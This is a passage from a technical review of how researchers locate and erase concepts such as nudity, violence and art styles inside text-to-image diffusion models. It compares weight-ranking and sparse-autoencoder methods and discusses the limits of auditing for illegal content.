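In Stable Diffusion 2.1, too, the classifier still recognised a church in 38.0 per cent of pictures after the edit for "church", down from 90.6 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that knowledge is localised in these models as well. Some content may remain recognisable because it depends on more weights, because the ranking is less accurate, or because the researchers removed too few weights. For the XL and 3.5 models, they removed at most 0.03 per cent of the parameters, a smaller share than in version 1.4, so the rows are not a fair comparison of how localised the content is.

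Even in version 1.4, the edit did not remove the ability completely. Attacks that used access to the edited model to search for prompts brought nudity back in 68 to 69 per cent of attempts. For an auditor, a success rate that high is better evidence that much of the ability lies outside the removed weights than that it is localised in them. Nguyen and colleagues count the results as further support for localisation, because their edit resisted attacks better than several other methods did.

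### Comparing activations with and without the concept

Gradients are not the only basis for a ranking. Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2025), in *ConceptPrune*, adapted the Wanda score, which other researchers had developed for shrinking language models. The score multiplies the size of a weight by the strength of the signal that reaches it:

score = |weight| × norm of the incoming activation

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared activations, here taken across all prompts and latent positions. A large weight scores low if almost no signal reaches it. Developers normally use Wanda to find the lowest-scoring weights, which they can delete with little loss, but ConceptPrune uses it to find the highest-scoring ones.

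Many weights score high for any picture, so the researchers also calculated scores for neutral prompts. To find weights for Van Gogh's style, they compared prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" with "a cat", starting from the same noise. They selected a weight if its score for the style prompts was among the top few per cent in its row of the weight matrix and higher than its score for the neutral prompts.

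Suppose a row contains these three weights, and the method keeps the top two:

| Weight | Size | Activation, style prompt | Activation, neutral prompt | Score, style prompt | Score, neutral prompt | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 10 | 12 | 8.0 | 9.6 | No |
| B | 0.3 | 20 | 5 | 6.0 | 1.5 | Yes |
| C | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | No |

A has the highest score for the style prompt, but it scores even higher for the neutral prompt. C scores higher for the style prompt than for the neutral one, but not high enough to make the top two.

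The weight is the same in both runs, so the comparison with the neutral prompt depends only on the activation. The comparison has no minimum margin, so an activation that rises from 10.0 to 10.1 passes just as one that rises from 1 to 10 does.

Chavhan and colleagues repeated the selection at each early denoising step and removed every weight selected at any of them. They worked in the second layer of each feed-forward network, after finding that the other layers they tried gave poorer results. The selected weights made up less than 3 per cent of those layers and, by their estimate, less than 0.12 per cent of the model.

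On 4,703 I2P prompts, the number of images with detected nudity fell from 796 to 47, or from 16.9 to 1.0 per cent of the prompts. This number is not comparable with CAD's, which is a count of labels rather than images. Both counts depend on NudeNet, which makes mistakes.

A further test supports the comparison with neutral prompts. The researchers removed the weights that responded more strongly to the neutral prompt. In the examples they show, the picture lost its object but kept the Van Gogh style. Ordinary damage to the model would not explain both results, although a few example pictures cannot show how often this happens.

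The separation is less clean for similar objects. An earlier version, *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024), reports that removing the English Springer also removed a few related dog breeds. Results for objects have also varied. After the edit for "church", 1.9 per cent of images were still recognisable in the 2024 version and 6.0 per cent in the 2025 version. Nguyen and colleagues got 21.0 per cent when they ran the method themselves. They had to choose one setting because the paper did not specify it, so an auditor would need the exact settings to reproduce a ranking.

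### The gradient test in Cones

An older method uses the same product as CAD for another purpose. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, wanted Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw a specific new subject, such as one particular cat, from a few photographs. Their objective was a loss, which falls as the model gets better at drawing the subject. They looked for weights in the attention layers where

weight × gradient of the loss > 0

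Slightly reducing the size of these weights lowers the loss. The slope may change as a weight shrinks, so the method sums the product at several points along the way and requires the total to exceed a threshold. It therefore depends less than CAD on the slope at a single point.

Liu and colleagues call the selected weights "concept neurons", which could mislead an auditor because switching them off makes the subject appear. A positive score in CAD's erasure test has the opposite meaning, because there J falls as the concept gets weaker. Anyone comparing two rankings has to check what each objective measures before interpreting the sign of a score.

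*Cones* also contains some evidence on whether the effects of weights add up. The researchers found one set of weights for a cat and another for a wooden pot, and combining the two sets let the model draw both subjects together. In the layer they examined, the two sets had only 2.42 per cent of their weights in common. A new set computed for both subjects at once shared just 53.27 per cent of its weights with the combined set. Adding separate rankings can therefore work in practice and still select quite different weights from a joint ranking.

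### Ranking by the drop in activation after erasure

Yang, Cao and Xu (2024), in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, began with two models: the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a copy that an existing method had retrained to stop drawing a concept. They gave both the same prompts and scored each neuron by how far its activation fell:

score = average total activation in the original − average total activation in the erased copy

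If a neuron's total activation is 50 in the original and 10 in the copy, its score is 40. The researchers treated the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer as related to the concept.

A large fall does not prove that the neuron produced the concept. Retraining may have changed an earlier layer so that the neuron receives less input. The ranking also inherits any flaws in the erasure method, and it requires a retrained copy before scoring can start. Nguyen and colleagues timed that retraining method at more than an hour and a half.

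Yang and colleagues tested their ranking by switching off the top-ranked neuron in each layer of the copy of the model retrained to avoid nudity. This removed more nudity but also made harmless pictures worse, raising the Fréchet Inception Distance from 14.32 to 17.31. They suggest that these neurons also contribute to other concepts.

They therefore developed an alternative that does not rank neurons. It attaches an adjustable switch to each weight and trains all the switches together on the erasure objective, much as *GAN Dissection* optimised its coefficients for units. The final version removed about 0.0012 per cent of the weights, and the distance was 13.60. On the I2P prompts, the number of NudeNet labels fell from 817 to 19.

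That is about one-hundredth of the share that ConceptPrune removes. The two methods work on different layers, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but a gap this large makes it hard to treat either one as the amount of the model that "contains" nudity. Each is the size of one set of weights whose removal was enough to suppress most of the detected content on one collection of prompts.

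### What the scores assume

| Score | What the auditor needs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Weight times gradient (CAD) | Images of the concept and a differentiable objective | The slope at the current weights predicts what happens at zero |
| Wanda score (ConceptPrune) | Matching prompts with and without the concept | Large weights with strong inputs matter most, whatever their sign |
| Summed gradient test (Cones) | A few images of the subject | A trend over small reductions continues until the weight is zero |
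| Drop in activation (Yang and colleagues) | A copy of the model with the concept erased | The neurons that became less active had helped to produce the concept |

A simplified case shows that CAD's assumption about small changes can hold for a single weight but fail for a group. CAD's erasure objective, J, is the squared distance between two noise estimates, one for the concept prompt and one usually for an empty prompt. Suppose the estimates differ by 10, so J is 10² = 100, and each weight contributes a fixed part of the difference. A weight that contributes 0.1 has a score of 2 × 10 × 0.1 = 2. Removing it lowers J to 9.9² = 98.01, a fall of 1.99, so the score is almost exact. For a group of weights that together contribute 5, the scores add up to 100, which predicts that removing the group will lower J to zero, but J falls only to 5² = 25.

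In this example, the predicted effect is too large, but the order of the weights is still correct. With stronger interactions, the order can also be wrong. Each of two weights may compensate for the loss of the other, so that removing either one has little effect but removing both has a large one. A component that matters can even have a score of zero.

The choice of objective also affects the ranking. Nguyen and colleagues avoided the ordinary training loss for erasure because earlier work found it gave worse results. Their replacement measures how much the concept prompt changes the noise estimate, which is only indirectly related to how the finished picture looks. It also treats the empty-prompt estimate as fixed when calculating gradients, so a weight that shifts both estimates equally can receive a score even though removing it would not change the distance between them.

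An empty prompt is a weak baseline for some categories. A prompt for a naked person adds a person as well as nudity, so the highest-scoring weights may be ones that help to draw people. ConceptPrune's paired prompts reduce this problem if the neutral prompt also asks for a person.

### Methods from 2026

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks whole linear modules, each containing an entire weight matrix, rather than single weights. The method runs the model once with a prompt for the concept and once with empty text, records each module's response over the denoising steps, and selects modules by comparing the two records. It then retrains the selected modules instead of setting their weights to zero.

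Linear modules occur in both U-Nets and diffusion transformers, so the method applies to models from Stable Diffusion 1 to FLUX. In comparisons with up to 15 other methods, Li and colleagues report a good balance between removing concepts and preserving other abilities. Their method also retrains the modules, so the result does not show how much of the benefit comes from the ranking. Ranking modules is also much coarser than ranking weights, because an auditor learns which part of the network to examine but not what matters inside it.

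Other researchers question whether the size of a weight is the right measure. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats a neuron's weights as an arrow with a length and a direction. In a small experiment on cross-attention layers, rotating all the arrows in a layer together slightly, without changing their lengths, clearly altered the "cat" the model drew. Rotating each arrow independently damaged the whole picture. The paper argues that direction carries more of a concept's meaning than length does. If this holds beyond that one experiment, it is a problem for the Wanda score, which ignores the sign of each weight and can therefore give the same score to weights that push the output in opposite directions.

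*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) raises the more basic objection that one neuron can carry information about several concepts, so even a perfect ranking of neurons would not let an auditor remove one concept without affecting others. The side effects in the CAD and activation-drop experiments are consistent with this. The paper proposes ranking the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. *OrthoEraser* (2026) does so by comparing how features respond to sensitive and ordinary prompts. It then sets the top features to zero and checks which other features change, to find those that an edit might accidentally damage.

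## What do sparse autoencoders find in image models?

*Concept Acupuncturist* raised the problem that a neuron can carry information about several concepts. Such neurons are called "polysemantic". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this problem by describing a layer's activations as a combination of learned directions, called features, instead of neuron by neuron.

### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

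In *TIDE*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) attribute polysemantic neurons to superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons.

A layer with only two neurons can represent three concepts. For example, one unit of "sea" might add (1, 0) to the two activations, one unit of "car" (0, 1), and one unit of "dog" (0.8, 0.6). The first neuron is then active for the sea and dogs, and the second for cars and dogs. An auditor who switched off the first neuron to remove the sea would also damage the dogs. But the three directions differ, so someone who knew them could often work out which concept produced a given pair of activations.

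### Encoder, sparsity rule and decoder

An SAE has to learn these directions from the activations alone. The encoder gives each feature a number, a sparsity rule keeps only the largest few, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from those:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec · z + b

Here x is the activation vector at one position in the latent, b is a learned offset, and z holds one number per feature. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the full set of columns is called the dictionary. It usually has several times as many features as x has entries. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to reduce

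loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α · L_aux

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by α, trains features that have stopped activating and would otherwise stay unused. Nobody has to specify the concepts in advance. Training the SAE requires only activation vectors, so the method also works on audio models.

In the two-neuron example, suppose b is zero, k is 1, and the encoder multiplies x by each of the three directions. For x = (4.1, 2.8), the results are 4.1 for sea, 2.8 for car and 4.96 for dog. TopK keeps only the dog feature, which is the correct one, and the decoder returns about (3.97, 2.98), with a squared error of 0.05.

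The SAE can also keep a feature whose concept is absent from the picture. A picture with three units of sea and three of car gives x = (3, 3). The results are now 3, 3 and 4.2, so the SAE again keeps only the dog feature, although the picture contains no dog. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so directions can overlap much less, but an active feature still does not prove that the concept is present.

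The reconstruction x̂ never matches x exactly, which leaves a remainder, e = x − x̂. Replacing x with x̂ would slightly change every picture even before researchers edited a feature, so they usually keep e and change only the part that the chosen features contribute. But an auditor who checks only the list of features will miss any prohibited content represented in e, and blocking features does not remove it.

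### SDXL Turbo: blocks with different roles

*One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to apply SAEs to a modern text-to-image model. The researchers used SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can generate an image in one to four denoising steps. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that bring in the prompt. The researchers ablated each block in turn, selected the four whose ablation had the largest visible effect, and trained a separate SAE for each on the difference between the block's output and its input. They collected 384 million activation vectors per block from 1.5 million prompts. The best SAEs had 5,120 features, of which 160 could be active at once.

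To test a feature, they added or subtracted its direction in a chosen area of the latent. One feature put tiger stripes on whatever they selected, including a pirate's face. From many such edits and the pictures that activated each feature most, they proposed a division of labour:

| Block | Proposed role |
|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Overall composition |
| mid.0 | Abstract information, role unclear |
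| up.0.0 | Local details |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style |

They then measured this with pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig instead of a bunny. They transferred the features that differed most between the two runs and counted how many came from each block. The features came mainly from up.0.1 when the prompts differed in colour, material, background or style, and mainly from up.0.0 for other changes. Few came from the composition block, which surprised them because it had a strong effect in their manual edits. The paired prompts described nearly the same scene, so there may have been little composition to change. An auditor who relied on paired prompts could miss a block for the same reason.

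In eight of nine kinds of edit, transferring features produced pictures that matched the new prompt better than transferring neurons did, for the same amount of change to the picture. The exception was deleting an object. In one example, the object moved to another part of the picture instead. Copying the whole activation, without any SAE, was also highly effective, so features are useful more for fine control than for the strength of their effect.

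Features learned from one-step generation also worked in the ordinary SDXL model with 25 steps, but classifier-free guidance complicated the edits. If a feature shifts a noise estimate by Δ, adding it to both the prompted and the empty-prompt estimate changes the combined result by (1 + w)Δ − wΔ = Δ. Adding it only to the prompted estimate changes the result by (1 + w)Δ, or 8Δ when w is 7. This simplified calculation assumes that the feature shifts both estimates equally, but it is consistent with what Surkov and colleagues saw. The tiger texture was invisible when they added it to both estimates and clear when they added it to one. An auditor who edited both estimates could wrongly conclude that a feature has no effect.

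### SAeUron: choosing features and blocking them

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used SAE features to stop a model from drawing particular objects and styles. They worked with a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles. They used 80 short prompts per object, each once without a style and once in each of the 50 styles, for a total of 81,600. They trained one SAE for objects and one for styles, each on activations from a single U-Net block across all 50 denoising steps.

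To find the features for a concept, they compared pictures with and without it:

score = (feature's average activation with the concept / sum of all features' averages with it) − (the same ratio without the concept)

Suppose a feature's average activation is 0.6 in pictures of dogs and 0.03 in other pictures, and the averages of all features add up to 30 in both cases. Dividing each average by 30 and subtracting gives the feature a score of 0.02 − 0.001 = 0.019. The division prevents features that are active in almost every picture from dominating the ranking. Most features scored close to zero for any given concept. Cywiński and Deja computed the scores separately for each denoising step, so the selected features can change as the picture develops.

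The highest-scoring features for dogs often matched parts of the animal, such as ears or paws. For cats, Cywiński and Deja cite a paw feature and a whisker feature as examples. A feature can therefore be easy to name and still cover only part of the concept an auditor is looking for.

Blocking a selected feature does more than set it to zero. Whenever its activation exceeds its overall average, the method replaces it with

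new activation = γ × average activation with the concept × current activation

where γ is negative. With γ = −1, an average of 0.6 and a current activation of 2, the new value is −1.2. The edit has removed the feature's contribution and then pushed the activations in the opposite direction. This makes the blocking stronger, but it weakens the evidence about where the content came from, since a push in the opposite direction can also cancel contributions from features that nobody selected. Setting the features to zero would be a better test of how much the model relies on them.

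Blocking one feature with γ = −1 worked well for all styles, but objects needed separate settings. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) later reran the object test in *SAEmnesia*, using the released SAEs and code. The table gives percentages of pictures, as judged by the benchmark's classifiers.

| Measure | Styles, original | Objects, original | Objects, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed concept not recognised | 95.80 | 78.82 | 87.16 |
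| Other concepts of the same kind recognised | 99.10 | 95.47 | 85.57 |
| Concepts of the other kind recognised | 99.40 | 95.58 | 74.14 |

The rerun removed more objects and damaged much more of everything else. A different number of blocked features or a different γ could explain this, since adjusting either setting to remove more objects also causes more damage. The two papers' results conflict more seriously on attacks. Cywiński and Deja report that adversarial prompts hardly affected their method. In the rerun, an attack with access to the model cut the share of pictures in which the removed object stayed unrecognised from 83.70 to 34.20 per cent. Some of the information needed to draw these objects must therefore get past the blocked features.

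In a separate test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, blocking nudity features reduced the number of NudeNet labels on the I2P prompts from 743 to 18. Slightly over half of the original labels were for armpits, bellies and feet, which few rules forbid showing. For the remaining categories, the count fell from 362 to 8.

Cywiński and Deja point out that the method had difficulty removing a concept while keeping similar ones, and removing abstract concepts that have no distinctive appearance. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could also remove the blocking, as with other methods that only steer generation.

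### TIDE: features in a diffusion transformer

Activations in a diffusion model look very different at the start of denoising, when the latent is mostly noise, and at the end. Huang and colleagues therefore gave the SAE the step number t. Before encoding, TIDE rescales and shifts the activations:

x_mod = x · (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

A small network calculates both values from t. The researchers trained a separate SAE for each of the 28 blocks of PixArt-α, with 80,000 pairs of prompts and images. They also tried training on a random sixteenth of the positions in each latent. These are the average results on 500 pairs that they had kept out of training:

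| Version | Mean squared error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.0123 | 0.935 |
| Ordinary SAE, sampled positions | 0.0126 | 0.962 |
| TIDE | 0.0102 | 0.944 |
| TIDE, sampled positions | 0.0102 | 0.964 |

Cosine similarity measures how closely the reconstruction's direction matches that of the original vector, with 1 as a perfect match. Sampling produced nearly all of the improvement in direction, while the step number mainly reduced the squared error. Even a similarity of 0.964 leaves about 7 per cent of a vector's squared length unexplained (1 − 0.964²), however well the reconstruction is scaled.

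Huang and colleagues used a large dictionary, with 73,728 features for vectors of 4,608 entries. Their sparsity setting of 5 per cent would allow about 3,700 features to be active at one position, compared with 32 in SAeUron. Thousands of active features are much harder for an auditor to check, but the pictures got worse when they lowered the setting to 3 per cent.

The researchers also measured how the reconstruction error affects image quality by inserting TIDE at different depths. The Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) was 7.30 for the unmodified model. It rose to 10.49 with TIDE in block 4 and 8.92 in block 10, but only to 7.64 in block 27 and 7.34 in block 28. The difference is probably because an error in an early block passes through all the later ones. Judged by its effect on the picture, an SAE's description is therefore least complete in the blocks where the model first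 sets out the scene. In block 27, an ordinary SAE scored 7.34, better than TIDE.

Huang and colleagues found features for depth and shadow, for classes such as eagles, and for details such as a beak. They looked for these features by averaging activations over 1,000 images that shared an element, which shows only a correlation. Editing features provided some causal evidence. For example, changing features in the second-to-last block removed the Rococo style from a building.

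In a safety test on I2P, TIDE had an attack success rate of 0.64 per cent, compared with 17.80 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.4. But Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a U-Net, and the comparison has no figure for PixArt-α without TIDE, so it does not show how much unsafe content TIDE's features removed from a diffusion transformer.

### Can one neuron account for harmful content?

In *A Single Neuron Works*, He, Weng and colleagues (2025) claim that "a single neuron can be responsible for the generation of harmful content". Their method, Single Neuron-based Concept Erasure (SNCE), trains an SAE on a middle layer of the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The "neuron" is one of the SAE's 3,072 features. Its direction can involve every entry of a text vector, so it is not a neuron of the image model in the usual sense.

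A language model wrote 100 pairs of prompts for each concept, one with the concept and one without, such as "a knife on wooden desk" and "a tool on wooden desk". The method keeps only features that are active for prompts with the concept and never for those without it. This rule excludes features for "desk", but it would also discard an otherwise good feature that was weakly active for a single neutral prompt. Some pairs also differ in more than the concept. In one, a sniper rifle with a steaming barrel becomes a camera with a steaming lens, so a feature for barrels could pass as a feature for guns.

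The method then ranks the remaining features by frequency and strength:

score = number of positions where the feature is active × average activation over all positions

The positions here are pieces of the prompt. The score multiplies a feature's average strength by the number of positions where it is active. The average already includes the positions where the feature is zero, so frequency counts twice. Suppose that, out of 1,000 positions, feature A is active at 100 with a strength of 0.2, and feature B at 50 with a strength of 0.4. Both average 0.02, but A scores 100 × 0.02 = 2 and B only 50 × 0.02 = 1. The ranking therefore favours features that respond to many wordings over those that respond strongly to a few.

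To erase a concept, SNCE subtracts the chosen feature's direction from the text vectors. According to the paper's formulas, the amount subtracted depends on how strongly a fixed list of words for the concept activates the feature, not on the user's prompt. SNCE would therefore subtract the same amount from a harmless prompt that doesn't activate the feature. The method is closer to steering every prompt away from the concept than to switching off a neuron.

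| Features changed | NudeNet labels |
|---|---|
| None | 646 |
| 1 | 25 |
| 10 | 23 |
| 20 | 17 |

Changing one feature suppressed most of the detected nudity on these prompts. Changing 20 removed about a third of what remained, so the top feature did not account for all of it. The researchers list I2P as part of the SAE's training text and also use it for this test, which could make the result look better than it would on new prompts.

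The result for violence was weaker. The share of images that a classifier flagged fell from 40.1 to 17.7 per cent, while an existing erasure method reduced it to 14.2 per cent. Of the prompts in P4D, a collection of adversarial prompts for nudity, 42.6 per cent still succeeded.

The strongest reason for caution is that the feature is in the text encoder. SNCE changes the model's representation of the prompt before it reaches the denoiser and leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged. The experiment supports the claim that one direction in the text encoder represents much of the information about nudity in an ordinary prompt, but it provides no evidence that a single component of the denoiser generates nudity in the image.

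### How much depends on the dictionary

Cassano and colleagues tested whether a concept has to be spread across several features. They took an SAE trained in the ordinary way and trained it further with labels, adding a loss that rewarded it for using one assigned feature for each of 70 objects and styles. For flowers, the top feature in SAeUron's dictionary scored 0.0166, and many others scored similarly low. After the extra training, one feature stood out with a score of 0.0404.

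Both cases used the same image model. Whether "flowers" appeared as one feature or many depended on how the researchers had trained the SAE, so an auditor cannot tell from one dictionary whether the model stores a concept in one place. Using a single feature reduced the search for good settings from 210 combinations to 7. It also resisted attack better, but the attack used in the SAeUron rerun still lowered the share of pictures in which the removed object stayed unrecognised from 97.60 to 57.50 per cent. Similar objects also continued to interfere with each other.

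Cassano and colleagues call the spread over several features "feature splitting", a term they take from *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a study of language models by Bricken and colleagues. Splitting may depend on dictionary size. A small dictionary might have one feature for weapons, and a larger one separate features for pistols, rifles and knives. An auditor who found and blocked only the pistol feature would then miss most of the category. Surkov and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both found that larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, but this does not show what the additional features represent.

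Retraining an SAE could also change its features. Training starts from random values, and the loss is low for any dictionary that rebuilds the activations well from a few features at a time, so two runs may learn different directions. An auditor can check this by training a second SAE from different random values and using cosine similarity to find the closest match to each feature. A feature that appears in both SAEs is less likely to be an accident of training. Editing a feature may change the image even if that feature appears in only one SAE, so a successful edit doesn't show that the feature would reappear after retraining.

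Rare concepts are also hard to capture, because the training loss is an average over all positions. A feature for a concept that occurs at one position in 100,000 lowers the average error by only 0.00001 if it reduces the error there by 1. A feature that reduces the error by only 0.1 at one position in 100 lowers the average by 0.001, a hundred times as much. When the number of features is limited, training favours the second feature.

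In their nudity test, Cywiński and Deja added two prompts for nudity to 30,000 everyday captions so that the SAE would learn features for it. Researchers in the United States, for example, could not lawfully do the same for CSAM. Cywiński and Deja report that their SAE could also block some concepts that were missing from the training prompts, and Cassano and colleagues report the same of theirs. This suggests that an SAE doesn't need training examples of every concept, at least when a new concept shares visible parts with familiar ones.

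## How is a unit tied to prohibited content and not to something similar?

Ablation can show that a model relies on a unit to produce pictures with a certain label, such as those in which NudeNet detects nudity. To conclude that the model relies on the unit for prohibited content in particular, an auditor also has to show that the label matches the prohibited category and that the unit matters much less for lawful pictures that look similar.

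### How errors in the labels affect a ranking

Labels come from a classifier, from the prompts, or from people who look at the pictures. Some classifier errors only make effects look smaller. Suppose a classifier flags a share r of the pictures that show the content and a share f of those that don't. If the content appears in a share p of all pictures, then

flagged share = r · p + f · (1 − p)

Suppose a classifier flags a fraction r = 0.8 of prohibited outputs and f = 0.1 of permitted ones. If ablating a unit lowers the true share of prohibited outputs, p, from 0.5 to 0.1, the flagged share falls from 0.45 to 0.17. The measured drop is 0.28, while the true drop is 0.4. Every unit's measured effect is its true effect multiplied by r − f, here 0.7, so the units' ranking doesn't change.

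This holds only if r and f are the same for all kinds of pictures. If the classifier also tends to flag beach scenes, a unit that produces beaches will rise in the ranking without contributing to the prohibited content. Ablation can also change r, because it may distort a picture so that the classifier misses prohibited content a person would still recognise.

Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers with the labels of their human annotators. These are the results for horror:

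| Classifier | Agreement with annotators (%) | Share of horror images found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VQA | 89.25 | 94.75 |
| CLIP | 74.57 | 48.17 |
| MHSC | 73.61 | 16.04 |

VQA uses a model that answers questions about images to check whether a picture shows any of a list of keywords. CLIP compares the picture with a short description of each theme, and MHSC is a classifier trained on labelled unsafe images. MHSC missed most of the horror, but its labels still matched the annotators' about as often as CLIP's did, because most of the pictures contained no horror. The researchers used VQA for their main tests, but its scores imply that about a quarter of the pictures it labelled as horror were not horror to the annotators. A ranking based on VQA would therefore partly reflect whatever those pictures have in common.

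When researchers use prompts as labels, the wording determines what they find. Chen and colleagues tested this with a negative prompt, which steers generation away from a chosen keyword. Steering away from "nudity" removed 80 per cent of the detected content from images generated from prompts about sex, but steering away from "sex" removed only 15 per cent for prompts about nudity. Steering away from "weapons" removed all the detected content for prompts about weapons and none for prompts about fights. Judging by the percentages, each result rests on about 20 images or fewer. Even so, an auditor who searched for violence using only prompts about weapons could miss much of the category.

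An audit can pick out the wrong unit even when the images are labelled correctly. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) notes that explicit pictures also contain other concepts, such as a face. Paired prompts help to exclude the units that draw these other concepts.

### What erasure methods remove besides their target

Chen and colleagues used VQA's labels to test how well 13 erasure methods could remove nudity, violence and horror together from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows five of the methods, and its last column gives the Fréchet Inception Distance for 10,000 everyday captions, where lower is better.

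| Method | Unsafe images removed (%) | Nudity removed, adversarial prompts (%) | Distance, everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 91.81 | 93.85 | 33.43 |
| Negative prompt | 71.65 | 6.02 | 26.32 |
| SalUn | 64.00 | 73.72 | 24.70 |
| MACE | 33.51 | 91.91 | 51.24 |
| ESD-u | 5.44 | 44.33 | 17.77 |

Safe Latent Diffusion and the negative prompt only steer generation, while the other three retrain weights. For the adversarial test, the researchers used versions aimed only at nudity, so the two percentages in each row come from different setups. Results can also depend heavily on the test prompts. For example, the negative prompt removed most unsafe images in the ordinary test but hardly any nudity in the adversarial one.

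ESD-u preserved image quality best but removed very little. It did much better when it had to remove only nudity, eliminating 62 to 81 per cent of detected cases, depending on the prompt collection. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to settings that need adjusting for each concept. Horror was particularly difficult for the methods that retrain weights, which the researchers think is because it depends on mood and atmosphere. An auditor would probably have the same difficulty locating units for a category with no consistent appearance.

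MACE damaged harmless content the most, and its pictures matched their captions worst, scoring 16.39 compared with 24.70 for ESD-u. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) and *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) also report that erasing one concept affects others.

Chen and colleagues also measured whether the methods focused on the parts of the body that make a picture explicit. Their score was the percentage of detected breasts, genitals and buttocks that a method removed, minus the percentage of detected feet, armpits and bellies it removed. SalUn scored −6.38 percentage points, so it removed feet, armpits and bellies more thoroughly. SalUn identifies the weights that are sensitive to unsafe images and then retrains them. The researchers suggest that the unsafe images led the model to associate the whole body with nudity. A ranking based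 on such images could likewise select weights that draw people in general. The score alone cannot show whether SalUn's problem arose in selecting the weights or in retraining them.

The evaluation excluded politically and legally sensitive topics, partly because the researchers could not detect and label them reliably. It therefore provides no direct evidence about illegal content.

### Why legal categories are harder to locate

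Nudity and violence have visible signs, but many legal categories depend on facts outside the image or recording, such as whether an adult agreed to an intimate image or a speaker agreed to have their voice cloned. With copyright, an auditor may find evidence that a model has memorised a photograph, but cannot tell from the network whether the developer had a licence or whether the copyright has expired.

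A person in a generated picture has no date of birth, so a classifier or reviewer can only judge how old the person appears to be. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024) notes that definitions of pornography vary between countries, and that pornography can differ from acceptable images in subtle ways that depend on context. *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction* (Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for detecting child sexual abuse imagery and cites interviews with law enforcement officers. The officers explained that nudity does not automatically make a picture indecent, and that posing or other images of the same victim can be better evidence.

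A picture can also break the law or a platform's rules because it combines elements that are allowed on their own. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) lists preventing such combinations as an open problem. Suppose a platform bans sexual images of real people, and one unit helps draw a certain actor's face while another helps draw nudity. Ablating either unit removes the banned combination, so both appear responsible, although neither is specific to it.

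To check this, an auditor can test each element separately as well as together. If ablating the face unit reduces the share of ordinary portraits in which the actor is recognisable from 80 to 20 per cent, and the rate of the banned combination falls by the same proportion, from 40 to 10 per cent, the effect on the face is enough to explain the result. Ablating a unit specific to the combination would reduce that combination but leave portraits of the actor and other nudes largely unchanged.

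One such test would not cover the whole category, because several different combinations can produce the same theme, as Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Erasing Concept Combination from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*. Kale and colleagues recommend searching for neurons that enable harmful combinations, but they say that auditing models for CSAM with mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, is unexplored.

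### What a result on a proxy supports

Since researchers cannot freely work with illegal images, they often study a related lawful category, such as adult nudity. Coelho and colleagues use the term "proxy tasks" for the substitutes used to develop detectors, such as detecting nudity, estimating age and recognising indoor scenes.

Proxies carry some relevant information. Coelho and colleagues cite work in which a detector performed better on abuse imagery after it was first trained on a nudity task. But they also cite a study in which detectors based on areas of bare skin easily confused abuse imagery with legal pornography. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* reports that systems that combine nudity detection with age estimation can also miss abuse imagery in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit.

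For this reason, the protocol of Coelho and colleagues ends with a test on real abuse imagery, carried out with law enforcement. An equivalent test of a generator would require making it produce illegal images, which most auditors cannot legally do. They therefore usually cannot check how well a finding about adult nudity applies to CSAM.

If ablating a unit removes adult nudity, an auditor can conclude that the unit contributes to adult nudity as the chosen detector defines it, at least for similar prompts. ConceptPrune's nudity result supports this kind of claim. The auditor may also reasonably suspect that the unit contributes to other content involving nudity. The result does not show that the unit drives CSAM or that removing it would prevent CSAM, some of which contains no explicit nudity. Finding a unit for adult nudity is also not evidence that a model can produce illegal images,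 since most models that draw people will have learned something about bare skin.

A method's failure on a proxy can be more informative than its success. If a method cannot reliably find or remove adult nudity, which researchers can test directly, they have little reason to trust it for a category they cannot test.

### Testing whether the link is specific

An auditor should first repeat the ablation with prompts that were not used in the search, including some that describe the content in different words. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) explains that some erasure methods remain tied to the prompts used for erasure, so related prompts with different wording can bring the content back. A unit found with a narrow set of prompts could likewise be specific to their wording.

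The auditor should also compare the selected units with random sets of the same size from the same layer, as *GAN Dissection* did for visual flaws. If the selected set were no different from 99 random sets, it would reduce the content more than all of them only once in 100 times. The random units should be about as strongly active as the selected ones, because removing strongly active units tends to damage any picture. The auditor also needs to measure the effect on new images, since the search picked the units for their effect on the original ones.

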